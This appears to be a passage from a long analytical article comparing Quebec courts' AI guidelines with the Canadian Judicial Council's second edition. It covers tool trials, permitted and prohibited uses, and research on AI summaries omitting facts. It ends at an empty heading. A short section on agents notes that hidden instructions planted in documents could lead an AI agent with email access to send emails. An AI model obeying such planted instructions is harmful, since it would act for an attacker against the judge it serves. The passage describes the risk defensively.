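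The court told the participants about this and instructed them not to enter personal information or confidential information about ongoing cases. Several judges praised the secure environment as the tools' main advantage over commercial products. The court had required that nobody train a model on the judges' inputs, and neither its own administration nor the justice ministry could read the conversations. But the judges still had to keep confidential case material out, much as the guidelines now require with any chatbot. The trial therefore never tested, at least officially, whether judges could trust the tools with case files, which is the main difference between an institutional tool and a consumer one.

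The Superior Court has no AI specialist on its staff to look after the tools, and it calls this the main operational constraint throughout the project. It can't hire one on its own because it controls neither its budget nor its hiring. The Quebec justice ministry has to authorize and pay for the position.

The ministry also provided the Microsoft environment and helped with security. But the government is often a party to cases before the court, and the ministry would weaken judicial independence if its technical choices affected what a judge's research tool returned. The court therefore limited what it told the ministry and other outsiders about how the tools worked, which left it with fewer people to ask for help. The court describes in-house expertise as a condition for all its other recommendations, including wider deployment.

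The same dependence on the government probably helps explain why the guidelines leave out law clerks. A spokesperson told Mach that the Superior Court has no AI policy for its support staff because they are government employees. However, the 2025 framework applied to the lawyers who support judges in the trial, so the court can evidently set some rules.

#### A tool that changes after the test

AI tools also need more upkeep than a digital law book. Before the launch, Microsoft replaced the model behind Copilot. The court says the change was from GPT-4.0 (it probably means GPT-4o) to GPT-4.1. The tools behaved differently enough that the court had to retest all nine, and the launch was delayed by several weeks. Later bugs interrupted the service and forced staff to reconfigure some of the tools.

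A court that wants to authorize an AI tool after rigorous evaluation faces a serious problem, because the version it evaluates may soon disappear. The Superior Court of Québec recommends testing after every platform update, giving judges a quick way to report anomalies, and having a procedure for suspending a tool. It expects these to be permanent costs. It also estimates that serving all its judges would use about ten times as much computing credit as the trial, but gives no dollar amount.

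A change of model can also improve results. On Posner and Saran's choice-of-law cases, GPT-5 did much better than the older GPT-4.1. Research tools running on a current model would very likely give a court more complete answers than those in the trial, but the court would have to run all the tests again to find out.

### The other courts, and the tools since March

The guidelines also had to suit three other courts, including the Court of Appeal, which had just run its own trial. In the spring of 2026, several of its judges spent a few weeks testing legal AI products for the court's technology committee. A spokesperson told Mach that the trial raised numerous concerns, and the court responded by barring its judges, clerks and other staff from using those products for the time being. Mach's article does not identify the products or the concerns, so it is unclear whether the Superior Court's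 narrower tools would have raised the same ones. The Court of Appeal also said it lacked the people and money to evaluate, buy and securely deploy such technology.

The Court of Québec declined to answer Mach's survey and the municipal courts did not take part, so it is unclear what, if anything, they have tested. Quebec's judicial committee on information security, created in 2023, set up a subcommittee on generative AI in 2025, where the four courts can compare results.

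The *La Presse* story about invented case law, which concerned a Superior Court judgment, appeared in the month the trial ended. The court declined to discuss the case in its report but stressed that the judge had issued the decision before the trial began, so the nine tools were not involved. The court saw the story as an illustration of why judges need controlled tools. Still, the timing probably did not help the case for wider deployment, because the story gave people who were already cautious a reason to slow down.

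In April, the Superior Court of Québec planned to make the most-used tools permanent, define permitted and prohibited uses more precisely, and assess whether to extend the tools to all its judges. The guidelines have since defined many of those uses. The court does not seem to have announced that it kept any of the tools. Given the wording of the guidelines, the court most likely stopped using the tools when the trial ended or is still only testing them.

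A permanent court-run AI tool has proved possible elsewhere in Canada, at least for easier work. In January 2026, the Federal Court of Appeal's registry launched Amicus, an assistant that answers registry employees' questions about procedure from a database the registry maintains, according to the Comité d'action. It has no role in judges' work on their cases.

Quebec's judges are now close to the situation that the trial was supposed to end. The Superior Court has no tool of its own to offer them, and it has joined guidelines that let judges use commercial chatbots for a few tasks. These include writing descriptive summaries of long documents, which the trial's tools would have declined to do.

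## The Canadian Judicial Council's three categories of use

On 20 October 2026, less than seven weeks after Quebec's courts announced their guidelines, the Canadian Judicial Council published the second edition of its own. The Council sorts judges' uses of AI by risk into three categories: permitted, limited and prohibited. The limited category covers tasks that a judge may give to an AI tool only with independent verification of the result. Quebec's courts have no comparable category.

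The new edition replaces the 2024 edition and is for federally appointed judges. Vernier (2026), in *IA : le Conseil canadien de la magistrature trace la ligne rouge*, points out that this includes the judges of Quebec's Superior Court and Court of Appeal. These Quebec judges now have two sets of advice on the same subject that aren't always consistent.

### The 2024 edition

*Guidelines for the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Canadian Courts* (2024), by Martin Felsky and Karen Eltis, set out the Council's first advice on AI. Eltis is the law professor who worries that judges who rely on AI give power to the companies that build it. The guidelines begin with the rule that no judge may delegate a decision, whether to a clerk, an assistant or a computer program. Quebec's courts later adopted this rule in almost the same form. But the guidelines also encourage judges to use the help they have,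 such as asking a clerk a legal question, having an assistant proofread a draft, or dictating to speech recognition software.

Much of the first edition was for the people who run courts. Before introducing AI, a court was supposed to assess formally and impartially how it would affect judicial independence, workload, backlogs, privacy, security, access to justice and the court's reputation. Felsky and Eltis suggested starting with a pilot project or a closed test environment, and repeating the assessment as the tools changed.

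Individual judges got less guidance. Felsky and Eltis warned that uploading a draft judgment to a free editing or translation website had serious privacy implications. They also advised judges to consider who can see the transcripts and summaries that videoconferencing software now produces. They wanted nobody to use AI without thorough training, a precondition that Shniger finds lacking in Quebec's guidelines.

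In a footnote, they doubted that people would always be able to verify AI output as models evolve. If they are right, Quebec's condition that judges verify everything may not be workable for long. The doubt seems more justified for some questions, such as whether a model's output infringes copyright, than for a summary of a lease, which a judge can always compare with the lease.

In *CJC AI Guidelines for Canadian Courts Leave Room for Improvement*, Escott called the first edition a significant step but found that it gave courts little practical direction on how to choose, assess and introduce AI tools. He is a research fellow at the University of Victoria and has drafted similar guidelines. His criticism seems fair, because Felsky and Eltis listed seven things to assess but did not say how to measure them or what result should stop a court from going ahead. A judge who wanted to know whether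 a chatbot could prepare a chronology would have found only general principles.

### From raising awareness to encouraging use

In 2024 the Council mainly wanted judges to know the risks, though it also encouraged appropriate uses. Mach (2026), in *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines*, reports that the stated objective of the guidelines' second edition is to encourage judges to use AI to support the administration of justice, in line with judicial principles. Quebec's chief judges had just promised to train their judges without encouraging them to adopt AI.

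Macintosh Zheng of Courtready told Mach that lawyers and adjudicators keep asking him which tasks suit AI, and that the Council's appendix of examples is a very useful answer. He also asked why the benefits of AI should stay on Bay Street, the Toronto street where many of Canada's largest law firms have their offices. He has a business interest in legal technology, but the question is reasonable. A large firm can buy secure tools and train its lawyers to use them, while the judge who reads their filings may lack both the tools and the training.

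Richard Wagner, Chief Justice of Canada and chair of the Council, called AI the most important technological development to affect the justice system in recent years. On the same day, the Council published separate guidance on digital evidence that may have been faked or altered with AI.

### The three lists

Vernier gives these examples for each category:

- Permitted: administrative and editorial help, organizing documents, chronologies based on undisputed facts, summaries that the judge then verifies, and improving the form of a text the judge has written.
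- Limited, because the risk is high: finding inconsistencies in the evidence, identifying ranges of sentences or damages, and translating preliminary reasons.
- Prohibited: uploading court documents to tools outside the court's control, settling questions of law or fact, assessing credibility, exercising discretion, and deciding guilt or sentence.

Mach describes the same categories as appropriate, high-risk and inappropriate uses, which sounds less like a set of orders.

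Two of the limited uses are very close to prohibited ones. Judges may use a tool to look for contradictions in testimony but not to assess credibility, and to find the usual range of sentences but not to choose the sentence. The Council seems to distinguish collecting material from weighing it.

Suppose a judge is sentencing a man for a break-in, and a tool reports that judges in similar cases imposed between 18 months and three years. The judge still chooses the sentence, but 12 months now looks lenient. If the tool missed several cases that ended in shorter sentences, the range is too high. The judge could look up every decision the tool cited, find that they are all real, and still have the wrong range. To verify the range independently, the judge would have to search for comparable cases without the tool, which is most of the work of establishing a range.

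Translation is much easier to check, at least for a bilingual judge or a court translator, who can compare the two texts. A mistake could still do harm, for example if "may" became "must" in an order, but this is a different kind of risk from an incomplete sentencing range. It is a little odd that the Council gives both uses the same label and remedy. Sentencing ranges look the most dangerous of the three limited uses.

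The need for verification doesn't neatly separate the limited category from the permitted one either, since a judge must also verify a permitted summary. The law professor Amy Salyzyn credits the Council with "ongoing thoughtful engagement", but her paper *Summarize This?* (2026) examines summaries more closely.

### The two texts, task by task

The table compares the Council's second edition with Quebec's guidelines, including their optional questionnaire, Annex A.

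| Task | The Council | Quebec's courts |
|---|---|---|
| Finding inconsistencies in evidence | Limited: needs independent verification | Advise against it in Annex A, and forbid it if the effect is to assess credibility |
| Translating preliminary reasons | Limited: needs independent verification | Advise against it, since judges should not give draft judgments to AI |
| Identifying ranges of sentences or damages | Limited: needs independent verification | Don't mention it, but Annex A advises against tasks that even indirectly concern the outcome |
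| Chronologies | Permitted, from undisputed facts | Permitted, from facts the judge has already identified |
| Summaries | Permitted, if the judge then verifies them | Permitted, if strictly descriptive and fully verified |
| Improving the judge's own prose | Permitted, for form | Permitted, for language only and not for draft judgments |
| Uploading court documents to outside tools | Prohibited | Permitted after a check, without confidential or identifiable data |
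| Assessing credibility or deciding the case | Prohibited | Prohibited |

Most importantly, the Council and Quebec's courts agree that judges must decide cases themselves. They also agree that AI can help with language, dates and summaries.

The Quebec guidelines and the Council differ slightly on chronologies. In a construction dispute, for example, the parties might disagree about whether the owner approved a change on 3 May. A Quebec judge who has identified the approval as a fact may include it in the list for the tool to put in order. Under the Council's wording, it should be left out because the parties dispute it. But the Council does not seem to require the judge to pick out the facts first, so a tool could probably build the chronology from a statement of facts signed by both sides, which would save more time than sorting a list the judge had already made.

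The Council and Quebec's courts differ more on the judge's own writing. The Council permits AI to improve the form of a text the judge has written, apparently without excluding draft judgments. It also accepts the translation of preliminary reasons, with verification, so it must expect judges to put some draft reasons into an AI tool. Quebec's courts advise judges to keep all drafts out of such tools. Judges may notice this disagreement most, because they mainly wanted AI for editing in the Superior Court's trial.

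#### Looking for contradictions

The search for contradictions is also the use that Shniger most regretted losing. Quebec's courts have a good reason to be wary of it, because a count of contradictions can look like a finding about who is lying. A tool might list nine in one witness's testimony and two in another's. All eleven could be real, but seven of the nine might concern the colour of a car that is irrelevant to the case.

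A judge can check the tool's list of contradictions quickly by comparing two passages for each entry. Finding contradictions the tool missed requires reading all the testimony. A judge working without the tool has to do that too, though, and may well overlook something important after a three-week trial. If the tool catches a witness's changed story about a crucial date that the judge would have missed, the party harmed by the change benefits.

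The Council's position is more convincing here, provided that the judge has heard the witnesses and formed a view before seeing the list of contradictions. Step 7 of Annex A in Quebec's guidelines gives almost the same advice about thinking first. Quebec's courts could have applied it to contradictions instead of advising against searching for them at all.

### Where the Council is stricter

The Council prohibits judges from uploading court documents to tools that the court does not control. Quebec's courts, however, let a judge give a party's document to a commercial tool if the judge has checked the file and it contains no confidential or identifiable data. This is the one clear case in which the Council's text, the more encouraging of the two, has the stricter rule.

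The Council's requirement of an institutional tool makes a big difference in Quebec, where no court has one. Both the Quebec guidelines and the Council's allow a Superior Court judge to use AI to summarize an engineer's report, but the judge currently has no tool that meets the Council's requirement. Redacting the report would not solve this, because the chatbot would still be an outside tool. The same problem applies to organizing documents, and to searching for contradictions if the judge uses a transcript from the court file.

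For judges subject to both texts, much of the disagreement between them has no practical effect yet. That will change when the Superior Court or the Court of Appeal authorizes a secure tool. The Council's prohibition would then no longer prevent limited uses, but Quebec's advice against them would remain until the courts revised it.

The Council's rule is also easier to follow. A judge knows whether a product belongs to the court, but may find it hard to decide whether a redacted document still contains "identifiable" details. However, the rule treats a published annual report the same way as a psychiatric assessment if both are court documents. It is less clear whether "court documents" includes a judge's own draft. A judge would be unwise to rely on that doubt to polish a draft with a commercial chatbot, given what Felsky and Eltis wrote in 2024 about free editing websites.

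### Who has to disclose what

The Council also addresses disclosure, which Quebec's courts leave out. Judges will not usually need to disclose their own use of AI, just as they don't usually need to disclose help from a law clerk, a legal researcher, translation software or a spelling checker. The court as an institution, however, must be open about which AI tools it uses and how. Mach quotes the Council as saying that courts should be ready to explain how they have evaluated, approved, governed and secured their systems, what the systems do, and who oversees them.

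Publicly describing the court's tools has some practical advantages over requiring individual declarations. If every judge had to declare each use of a grammar checker, the declarations would soon become meaningless, and a losing party might appeal over a minor punctuation correction. Litigants can also learn things from a public description that they would not learn from an individual declaration, such as whether anyone tested the tool.

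But the comparison with clerks and spelling checkers suits administrative and editorial help better than it suits the limited category. A defendant whose judge used AI to find the usual sentencing range has good reason to want to know, because his lawyer could then point out cases the tool had missed. The word "usually" leaves room for disclosure in such a case. The Council would do better to require it there, since the tool's answer could affect how long someone spends in prison.

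Lee wants litigants to be able to find out about any AI used in their own case. The Council meets only part of that demand, and in Quebec almost none of it yet, because a court with no AI tool has none to describe and a judge who privately uses a commercial product generally doesn't have to mention it. The duty of openness therefore covers the safest tools but not the riskiest. The companion list of tools that Quebec's courts may publish would help once they have tools to list.

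Some courts expect more openness about AI use from litigants than the Council expects from judges. According to Law360, by the end of 2023 the Federal Court and one court each in Manitoba, Nova Scotia and Yukon required people to tell the court when they had used AI. The difference is defensible because litigants are trying to persuade, while judges have to give reasons that an appeal court can review, but litigants may still find it unfair.

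### New tools, hidden instructions and agents

The second edition also covers how courts should manage AI tools, from evaluating them before deployment to monitoring them afterwards. The Superior Court's trial, in which Microsoft replaced the underlying model before the launch, showed why both are necessary.

The Council has added hidden instructions to its list of concerns, as Quebec's courts did in September. It also discusses autonomous AI agents, which Vernier describes as a future matter. An agent is a program that carries out a series of steps towards a goal without a person approving each one. A judge might ask one to prepare the file for a hearing, and it could open the exhibits, look up the cited cases, draft a summary and flag what seemed to be missing.

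AI agents are hard to fit into the three categories because the categories sort tasks, and an agent chooses some of its own tasks. Preparing a file sounds like organizing documents, which the Council permits. But while preparing it, the agent may decide which exhibits matter or compare two witness statements without being asked. A judge who asked only for a permitted use could therefore get a limited or prohibited one without noticing.

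Hidden instructions are also more dangerous with an agent than with a chatbot, because an agent with access to the judge's email could follow them and send emails. Courts would therefore need to restrict what an agent can open and do, as well as check what it writes. Quebec's courts do not discuss agents separately, but their condition of full and continuous human control would be very hard to meet with software designed to work unattended.

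### Two texts for some judges and one for others

Superior Court and Court of Appeal judges have to consider both Quebec's guidelines and the Council's edition. Neither appears to explain what happens when the two conflict. Quebec's chief judges signed their guidelines seven weeks before the Council published its lists, so they could not have responded to those lists. Vernier describes the Council's edition as an addition to Quebec's guidelines.

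A judge can avoid any conflict between the two texts by following the stricter one on each point, because the Council encourages judges to use AI but does not require it. A Superior Court judge who does this would not put draft judgments into AI tools, use them to search for contradictions, or enter court documents into commercial chatbots, and would therefore have fewer options than under either text alone.

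A judge who wanted more freedom could argue about which text carries more weight. In its release on the first edition, the Canadian Judicial Council (2024) explained that chief justices are responsible for the day-to-day administration of justice in their own courts, because judicial independence requires courts to manage their own operations. That favours Quebec's text on questions such as which software a court allows on its computers. It matters less for how an individual judge prepares a decision, because each judge decides cases independently of the chief justice and Quebec's chief judges describe most of their text as recommendations.

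The Council handles complaints against these judges. A Superior Court judge who used a secure court tool to find contradictions, and checked the results, would probably have a good answer to a complaint, because the Council accepts that use. A judge who redacted an exhibit and uploaded it to a commercial chatbot would have more reason to worry, because the Council prohibits this even though Quebec's courts allow it under their conditions.

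The institutions are less at odds than they seem, because the chief justices of the Superior Court and the Court of Appeal, who signed Quebec's guidelines, are members of the Council by virtue of their office. They may see no conflict between the two texts. The Council writes for courts across Canada, including any that have or will soon have secure tools, while the Quebec text is for four courts that have none. That would explain the difference over draft judgments quite well, but not the difference over contradictions, because a secure tool influences a judge's view of a witness just as much as an insecure one.

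The Court of Appeal added a third rule for its judges, barring them from using the legal AI products it tested in the spring.

Only Quebec's guidelines apply to judges of the Court of Québec and the municipal courts. The Conseil de la magistrature du Québec, which handles complaints against them, doesn't have to accept the Council's categories. Two judges in the same courthouse may therefore have different options. For example, a Court of Québec judge can use a commercial tool to summarize a carefully redacted exhibit, but a Superior Court judge can't. A litigant would have trouble guessing this, since the Superior Court's judges have the Council's encouragement and hear the larger claims and more serious crimes.

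### Other courts in Canada

Canadian Lawyer surveyed 51 courts in spring 2026, and 21 answered. Eleven told Mach that the Council's guidelines shape how their judges approach generative AI. Other courts had no AI policy yet but were considering one. For the courts that did not answer, Mach relied on published notices and practice directions, which mostly concern what litigants file and may reveal little about what judges do.

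Eleven out of 21 is a good result for a document without legal force, but courts that follow a national text may have been more willing to answer. All eleven were referring to the 2024 edition, and some may now have to decide whether their judges can use AI for tasks they had assumed were off limits. Ontario courts were still developing policies in June, according to Law Times' *Ontario judges weigh AI's risks and rewards in the courts* (2026).

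In December 2023 the Federal Court announced that it would not use AI in decision-making without first consulting the public, according to Torys' *Is AI judging me?*. Neither the Council nor Quebec's courts have made this promise. For internal administrative uses, the Federal Court committed to seven principles: accountability, respect for fundamental rights, non-discrimination, accuracy, transparency, cybersecurity and keeping a human in the loop. An earlier strategic plan, quoted by Felsky and Eltis, showed the court's interest in using AI for online forms and possibly for mediation, but not for deciding contested disputes.

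Federal Court judges are federally appointed, so the Council's categories apply to them too. It is unclear whether a limited use, such as looking for contradictions, would count as AI "in decision-making" and trigger the consultation. The court would be wise to consult anyway, because people are more likely to accept such a use if they hear about it before it starts.

### Guidance abroad

The Administrative Office of the US Courts issued interim guidance on AI for the federal courts on 31 July 2025. Its director, Robert Conrad, described the guidance that October in a letter to Senator Charles Grassley, who had asked about AI errors in two judges' orders. The guidance allows judges and staff to use and experiment with AI, but cautions them against delegating core judicial functions, such as deciding cases, and advises them to verify the tools' output. It also encourages them to consider whether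 to disclose their use of AI, and encourages individual courts to adopt their own policies. American judges therefore have more discretion than Quebec's, and more responsibility for working out the details.

Quebec's courts are evidently not unusual in barring judges from delegating decisions to AI. Australia's Supreme Court of Victoria issued guidelines for its judges together with a practice note on AI. Digital Watch's *Practice Note on AI issued by Australia’s Supreme Court of Victoria* reports that the court allows generative AI for supporting uses but not for judicial decision-making. Brazil's National Council of Justice lets judges use AI for support but leaves them responsible for the final decision, according to the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Appendix C*.

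Judges in England and Wales already have support for using AI that Quebec's judges lack. The UK Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), dated 8 October, replaced a version from that April and gives examples of potential uses as well as risks. According to EIN, a British immigration law service, the guidance says that judges must verify all output and enter nothing confidential into public tools, and that AI may support their reading of the evidence but not replace it. But judges can use Microsoft's Copilot Chat through their court accounts, and the New Law Journal reports that the senior judges have assured them that what they enter there stays secure and private.

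## Whether a summary can leave judgment to the judge

The Canadian Judicial Council and Quebec's courts let judges use AI to summarize evidence if they check the result, though the Superior Court had set the AI tools it tested to decline long summaries. Quebec's courts also limit AI to descriptive selection and leave normative selection, or deciding what matters, to the judge.

But every summary has to drop something, and dropping a sentence usually means judging that it isn't relevant.

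### One witness, two accurate summaries

Suppose a woman named Roy sues a bakery after falling on its icy steps. The employee who opened the shop that morning testifies:

> I got in around half past six and salted the steps before I opened, like every morning in winter. It had rained overnight. I used up what was left in the bag, maybe a third of it, and texted the owner that we needed more. Around eight a customer told me the steps were slippery. I looked out and they seemed fine to me. Ms. Roy fell at about nine, on her way out. She had running shoes on and a coffee in each hand. I went straight out to help her. I think I salted the bottom step too, but I couldn't swear to it.

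A tool could shorten this to a little over half its length:

> The employee arrived around 6:30 and salted the steps before opening, as he did every winter morning. He later looked out at the steps, which seemed fine to him. Ms. Roy fell at about 9, on her way out. She was wearing running shoes and had a coffee in each hand. He went straight out to help her.

It could also produce this:

> The employee salted the steps before opening. It had rained overnight. He used what was left in the bag, about a third of it, and texted the owner that they needed more. Around 8, a customer told him the steps were slippery. Ms. Roy fell at about 9. He thought he had salted the bottom step but could not swear to it.

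The first summary describes a careful employee and a customer with her hands full. The second describes a shop that is running out of salt and has had an hour's warning. Both follow the order of the witness's testimony without commenting on his credibility. A judge who checked each sentence against the transcript would find no mistake in either.

A fairer summary would mention both the warning and the coffees. But a person knows to keep them because the case is about whether the bakery took reasonable care and whether Roy was partly to blame. If the same employee were suing for unpaid wages, his arrival time would be crucial and the summary could omit the salt. Which details a fair summary includes depends on the legal question, so it is hard to write one without deciding what is relevant.

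Something similar happened with a real pair of summaries. In *Judging AI* (2025), the US federal judge Xavier Rodriguez describes a trial over a Texas election law, with about 80 witnesses and more than 5,000 pages of transcript. He asked an intern and a commercial AI tool, Merlin, to summarize how curbside voting works for people who cannot enter a polling place. The intern ended by noting that the process may take more than 45 minutes. Merlin's longer summary gave no waiting time but included testimony that curbside voting is as secure as voting indoors.

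A 45-minute wait could matter a great deal in a lawsuit about burdens on voters. But the comparison isn't a fair test of the tool, because the intern's summary was based on one witness on one day and Merlin's drew on several. Rodriguez found the intern's version more focused and Merlin's more general, and he used Merlin's as a starting point for finding the evidence.

### How far the courts' distinction holds

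A tool can shorten a trial transcript without taking a view of the case by cutting greetings, false starts and repeated questions, which transcripts are full of. Reducing ten pages to eight this way is close to pure description, but reducing 200 pages to one is different, because nearly everything the tool drops is testimony about the events.

The distinction is therefore one of degree, although the courts drew it between two kinds of selection. It works well for light editing but badly for heavy compression, where a summary would most help a busy judge. The guidelines set no limit on length, and the Superior Court's crude rule against summarizing long texts arguably dealt with the problem more directly.

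Judges can make more of the selection themselves by choosing the topics. A judge in the bakery case could ask for everything the employee said about the condition of the steps, in order and with page references. The answer should include the rain, the warning and the doubtful bottom step. Whether it includes the half-empty bag of salt would still depend on the tool, but the judge would have made the main choice about relevance.

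Rodriguez reached a similar conclusion when he had Merlin draft findings on one part of the Texas law, after he had published his own. Its first draft ran to 12 pages, of which two or three were relevant. To get something usable, he had to put some of his own judgments about the facts and claims into the request. Merlin ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now an old model. A current one would very probably stay closer to the subject, but a judge would still have to specify what the subject was.

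He also noticed that Merlin had applied the legal standard that the plaintiffs proposed. He had chosen the same standard himself, but he suspected that the tool had used it because the plaintiffs had filed more briefs. If he was right, a summary of a whole file could favour whichever side wrote more, which would be a serious problem now that AI makes it so easy to write more.

The guidelines are also slightly inconsistent about how to assess a summary. Step 4 of Annex A is about the judge's instructions, while section 4.3 also covers the effect of using AI. A judge who asks for a strictly descriptive summary passes step 4 whichever version of the bakery testimony the AI produces, but either version could fail section 4.3.

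### Two opposite objections

Salyzyn wrote about summaries in her column of 27 October 2026 in the online legal magazine Slaw, a week after the Council published its second edition. Summaries are a good topic to pick from the Council's and Quebec's texts because they look like one of the safest uses of AI.

*Canadian Courts and Generative AI*, an earlier Slaw column, explains why that appearance may mislead. It argues that courts tend to treat "assistive" uses as low-risk and so don't examine them closely. For factual summaries, it gives the example of word choice. When researchers had ChatGPT write reference letters, it tended to call men "respectful" and "reputable" and women "warm" and "emotional". A similar pattern in a summary of testimony would be hard for a judge to catch, since no single word would be false. In the bakery case, a tool might write that the employee "admitted" he could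 not swear to the bottom step, which sounds worse than "said".

The column also points out that a judge may double-check only the testimony that the judgment will rely on, so a mistake elsewhere could still affect the judge's general opinion of a witness. This point is about AI transcripts, but it applies equally to summaries. Quebec's courts address the problem in principle by requiring judges to verify everything.

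Shniger, who wants judges to be able to use AI to find inconsistencies, considers the distinction between the two kinds of selection unworkable, Canadian Lawyer reports.

The bakery testimony gives him some support. A tool used to find inconsistencies would probably put the employee's statement that he salted the steps next to his doubt about the bottom one, and the first summary left that doubt out. A list of inconsistencies is also openly selective, whereas a smooth summary reads as though it were complete. Of these two uses, Quebec's courts have in effect permitted summarizing, where the selections are harder to see.

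Such a list could colour the judge's view of a witness. That risk is a reason to control when the judge sees the list, but it doesn't show that the summary is neutral. Shniger and the column in Slaw are both right that a tool cannot summarize much without judging what matters. They disagree mainly about how much a judge can safely do with the result.

### What AI summaries leave out

On the available evidence, AI summaries omit facts more often than they invent them. *ARC* (2025) tested how well language models keep the important arguments when they summarize long documents, including Canadian legal opinions from CanLII. Missing facts were the main source of error for every model, well ahead of false ones. The models did worse on the legal opinions than on a second set of documents, apparently because the important arguments are far apart in long texts.

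On that second set, the best model's summaries came close to those written by people. That model, Qwen-2.5-7B, was small even in 2025, and the strongest current models would very likely leave out less. But a published judgment is easier to summarize than three days of testimony, because the judge has already organized it and stated the conclusion.

The most detailed recent figures come from medicine. Lin and Welch (2026), in *OmitEHR*, built a program to find what AI summaries of patient records leave out. They trained it on summaries clinicians wrote before language models were widely used, so it learned which sentences clinicians tend to include. The program lists any such sentence an AI summary does not cover. Two doctors reviewed its lists for 25 hospital admissions without knowing which method had produced them. They confirmed an average of 5.6 clinically meaningful omissions per summary.

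That average includes omissions that only one of the two doctors thought meaningful, so it is on the high side. The program could detect omissions only because it had learned from professionals what matters. A version for courts would have to learn from judges what is relevant, so it would itself be making normative selections in order to check whether a summary had avoided them.

Asking a second AI tool to check the first for omissions doesn't work well either. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested language models as graders of clinical notes, each paired with an error-free version. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than a coin flip, the eight grader setups scored between 0.79 and 0.94 for added or altered content, but between 0.50 and 0.63 for omissions.

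Even the best grader scored only 0.68 when the missing fact was critical. Its score fell to 0.53 when the note had stated a fact twice and only one mention had disappeared. Witnesses often repeat themselves with small changes that matter, so this weakness would be a problem in court. The courts seem right to insist that judges go back to the source rather than to another tool.

Software can help a person do that checking. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) presents a system for summaries of depositions, the sworn testimony that lawyers take before a trial. The system uses a list of short facts to help the user compare two summaries or improve one. The paper describes the standard automatic scores for summaries as inadequate for legal texts. In the bakery case, a list like this would immediately show that the first summary lacks the customer's warning,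 but only if the list included the warning.

### Whether a summary anchors the judge

Cognitive anchoring affects judges as it does other people. Thomson Reuters describes a study in which researchers from Cornell and Vanderbilt universities tested 167 US federal magistrate judges and found that anchoring and framing influenced their decisions in ways that could produce errors. Later research found that irrelevant numbers skewed damages and sentences. There is some evidence that judges can compensate for a bias if they know about it and want to correct it.

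*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, lists several more studies of anchoring in judges and jurors, published between 2006 and 2021, before chatbots were widely used. The anchor in such studies is typically a number, such as the sentence a prosecutor demands. A summary influences a judge through what it emphasizes, which is closer to framing, so studies of numerical anchors may not show how strong that influence is.

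Most research on AI output has involved people other than judges and tasks other than reading summaries. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reviews work on automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount whatever contradicts it. In aviation and monitoring, the bias leads people to follow wrong advice and to overlook problems the system failed to flag. A judge relying on an incomplete summary would make a very similar mistake by overlooking what it left out.

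The report also describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of an AI system's suggestions, some of which were wrong. Participants corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, and when they had a favourable view of AI. Going back to a transcript takes much more effort than correcting a label. But judges have a stronger reason to be careful, and the report notes that accountability appears to affect the size of the bias.

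Expertise weakens the influence of AI suggestions but doesn't seem to remove it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that people working in pathology shifted their assessments towards an AI system's predictions, whether or not the system was accurate. Time pressure made the shift larger. Those who reported more professional experience relied on the system less, although the study warns that they may also ignore good advice. An experienced judge with a heavy caseload would have some protection from experience but would also face time pressure.

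The public may not push judges to check carefully. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, ran two experiments with 7,651 participants, who rated the fairness of sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. They rated decisions by an algorithm as less fair than decisions by a person. If a person reviewed the algorithm's recommendation and kept the final say, the gap disappeared overall, even when the review was minimal. (Among Black liberals it only shrank.)

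This weakens step 8 of Annex A, where judges ask whether a planned use could be disclosed without harming public trust. The participants rated recommendations, not summaries, but if people react to both the same way, a judge who barely glanced at the source could honestly answer yes.

### The missing evidence on sitting judges

No published study appears to have tested whether an AI summary that leaves something out changes what a sitting judge decides. In the closest large experiment, *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges in 118 Pakistani courts to three groups. The first had access to JudgeGPT, an assistant built on Pakistani law, and training in how to use it. The second had access to the assistant and a general course on technology and law. The third had only the general course.

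Courts with more judges from the first group resolved more cases, about 1,848 more a year (6.3%) at the median level of exposure. Appeals fell slightly, and the measured quality of the judges' writing rose slightly. The specific training also led judges to use the tool less for open legal questions and more for limited tasks such as improving text and summarizing, which the researchers consider better suited to it.

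These results are encouraging, and they come from real judges with real cases. They don't settle the question about summaries, because the researchers varied judges' access to the whole assistant, not the content of its summaries. According to The Decoder, about a fifth of requests asked JudgeGPT to evaluate decisions or draft reasoning, so any effect of summaries would be mixed with the effects of those uses. Appeal rates may also miss harm caused by summaries, because a party who loses when a summary omits a warning about slippery steps may never learn that there was a summary.

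Quebec's own trial can't fill the gap. The Superior Court of Québec only asked its judges whether AI had influenced them.

### Whether checking leaves any time to save

The courts rely on two safeguards against a misleading summary. The judge must check the whole summary against the source, and under the optional Annex A the judge should form an analysis before opening the tool.

The time the first safeguard takes is easy to estimate. *Judging AI* gives a common rule of thumb that an experienced lawyer or paralegal summarizes about 25 pages of deposition testimony in an hour, so a 200-page transcript would take eight hours. Rodriguez's own clerks and interns took much longer. Suppose that reading the same transcript takes a minute a page, or three hours and 20 minutes, and that an AI summary of it has 40 sentences, each with a source link that takes a minute to check.

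| What the judge does | Time | What it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Writes a summary without AI | 8 hours | Whatever the judge notices |
| Checks each sentence of an AI summary through its link | 40 minutes | False or distorted statements |
| Rereads the whole transcript with the AI summary in hand | 3 hours 20 minutes | False statements and omissions |

Checking through the links saves more than seven hours but catches no omissions, which are the more common fault. Rereading everything catches them. It still saves more than four and a half hours for a judge who would otherwise have written a summary by hand, but nothing for one who would have read the transcript. For judges who would have read the transcript, section 7.1's warning that checking may cancel the gains is, if anything, too mild.

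As a middle course, the courts accept in section 5.3 that judges may, depending on the case, verify a summary against their own notes. A judge who heard the bakery employee and wrote "customer warned him at 8" would notice in seconds that the first summary lacks the warning. This check still saves time, and it catches omissions of points the judge already thought important, but not of points the judge overlooked in the courtroom. It is also much less useful to appeal judges, who work from the written record rather than hearing the witness.

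The second safeguard works best when a judge hears a case in March and writes the judgment in September. By then the judge has formed a view of the witnesses, ideally in written notes, and needs a reminder of the details. A slanted summary could still reshape a fading memory, but the judge could compare it with those earlier notes. The safeguard works poorly when a judge wants a summary to understand a file quickly before a hearing, because the judge has not yet formed an analysis to protect. That judge should read the main documents first, even though this takes much of the time the summary was meant to save.

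### An experiment that would settle it

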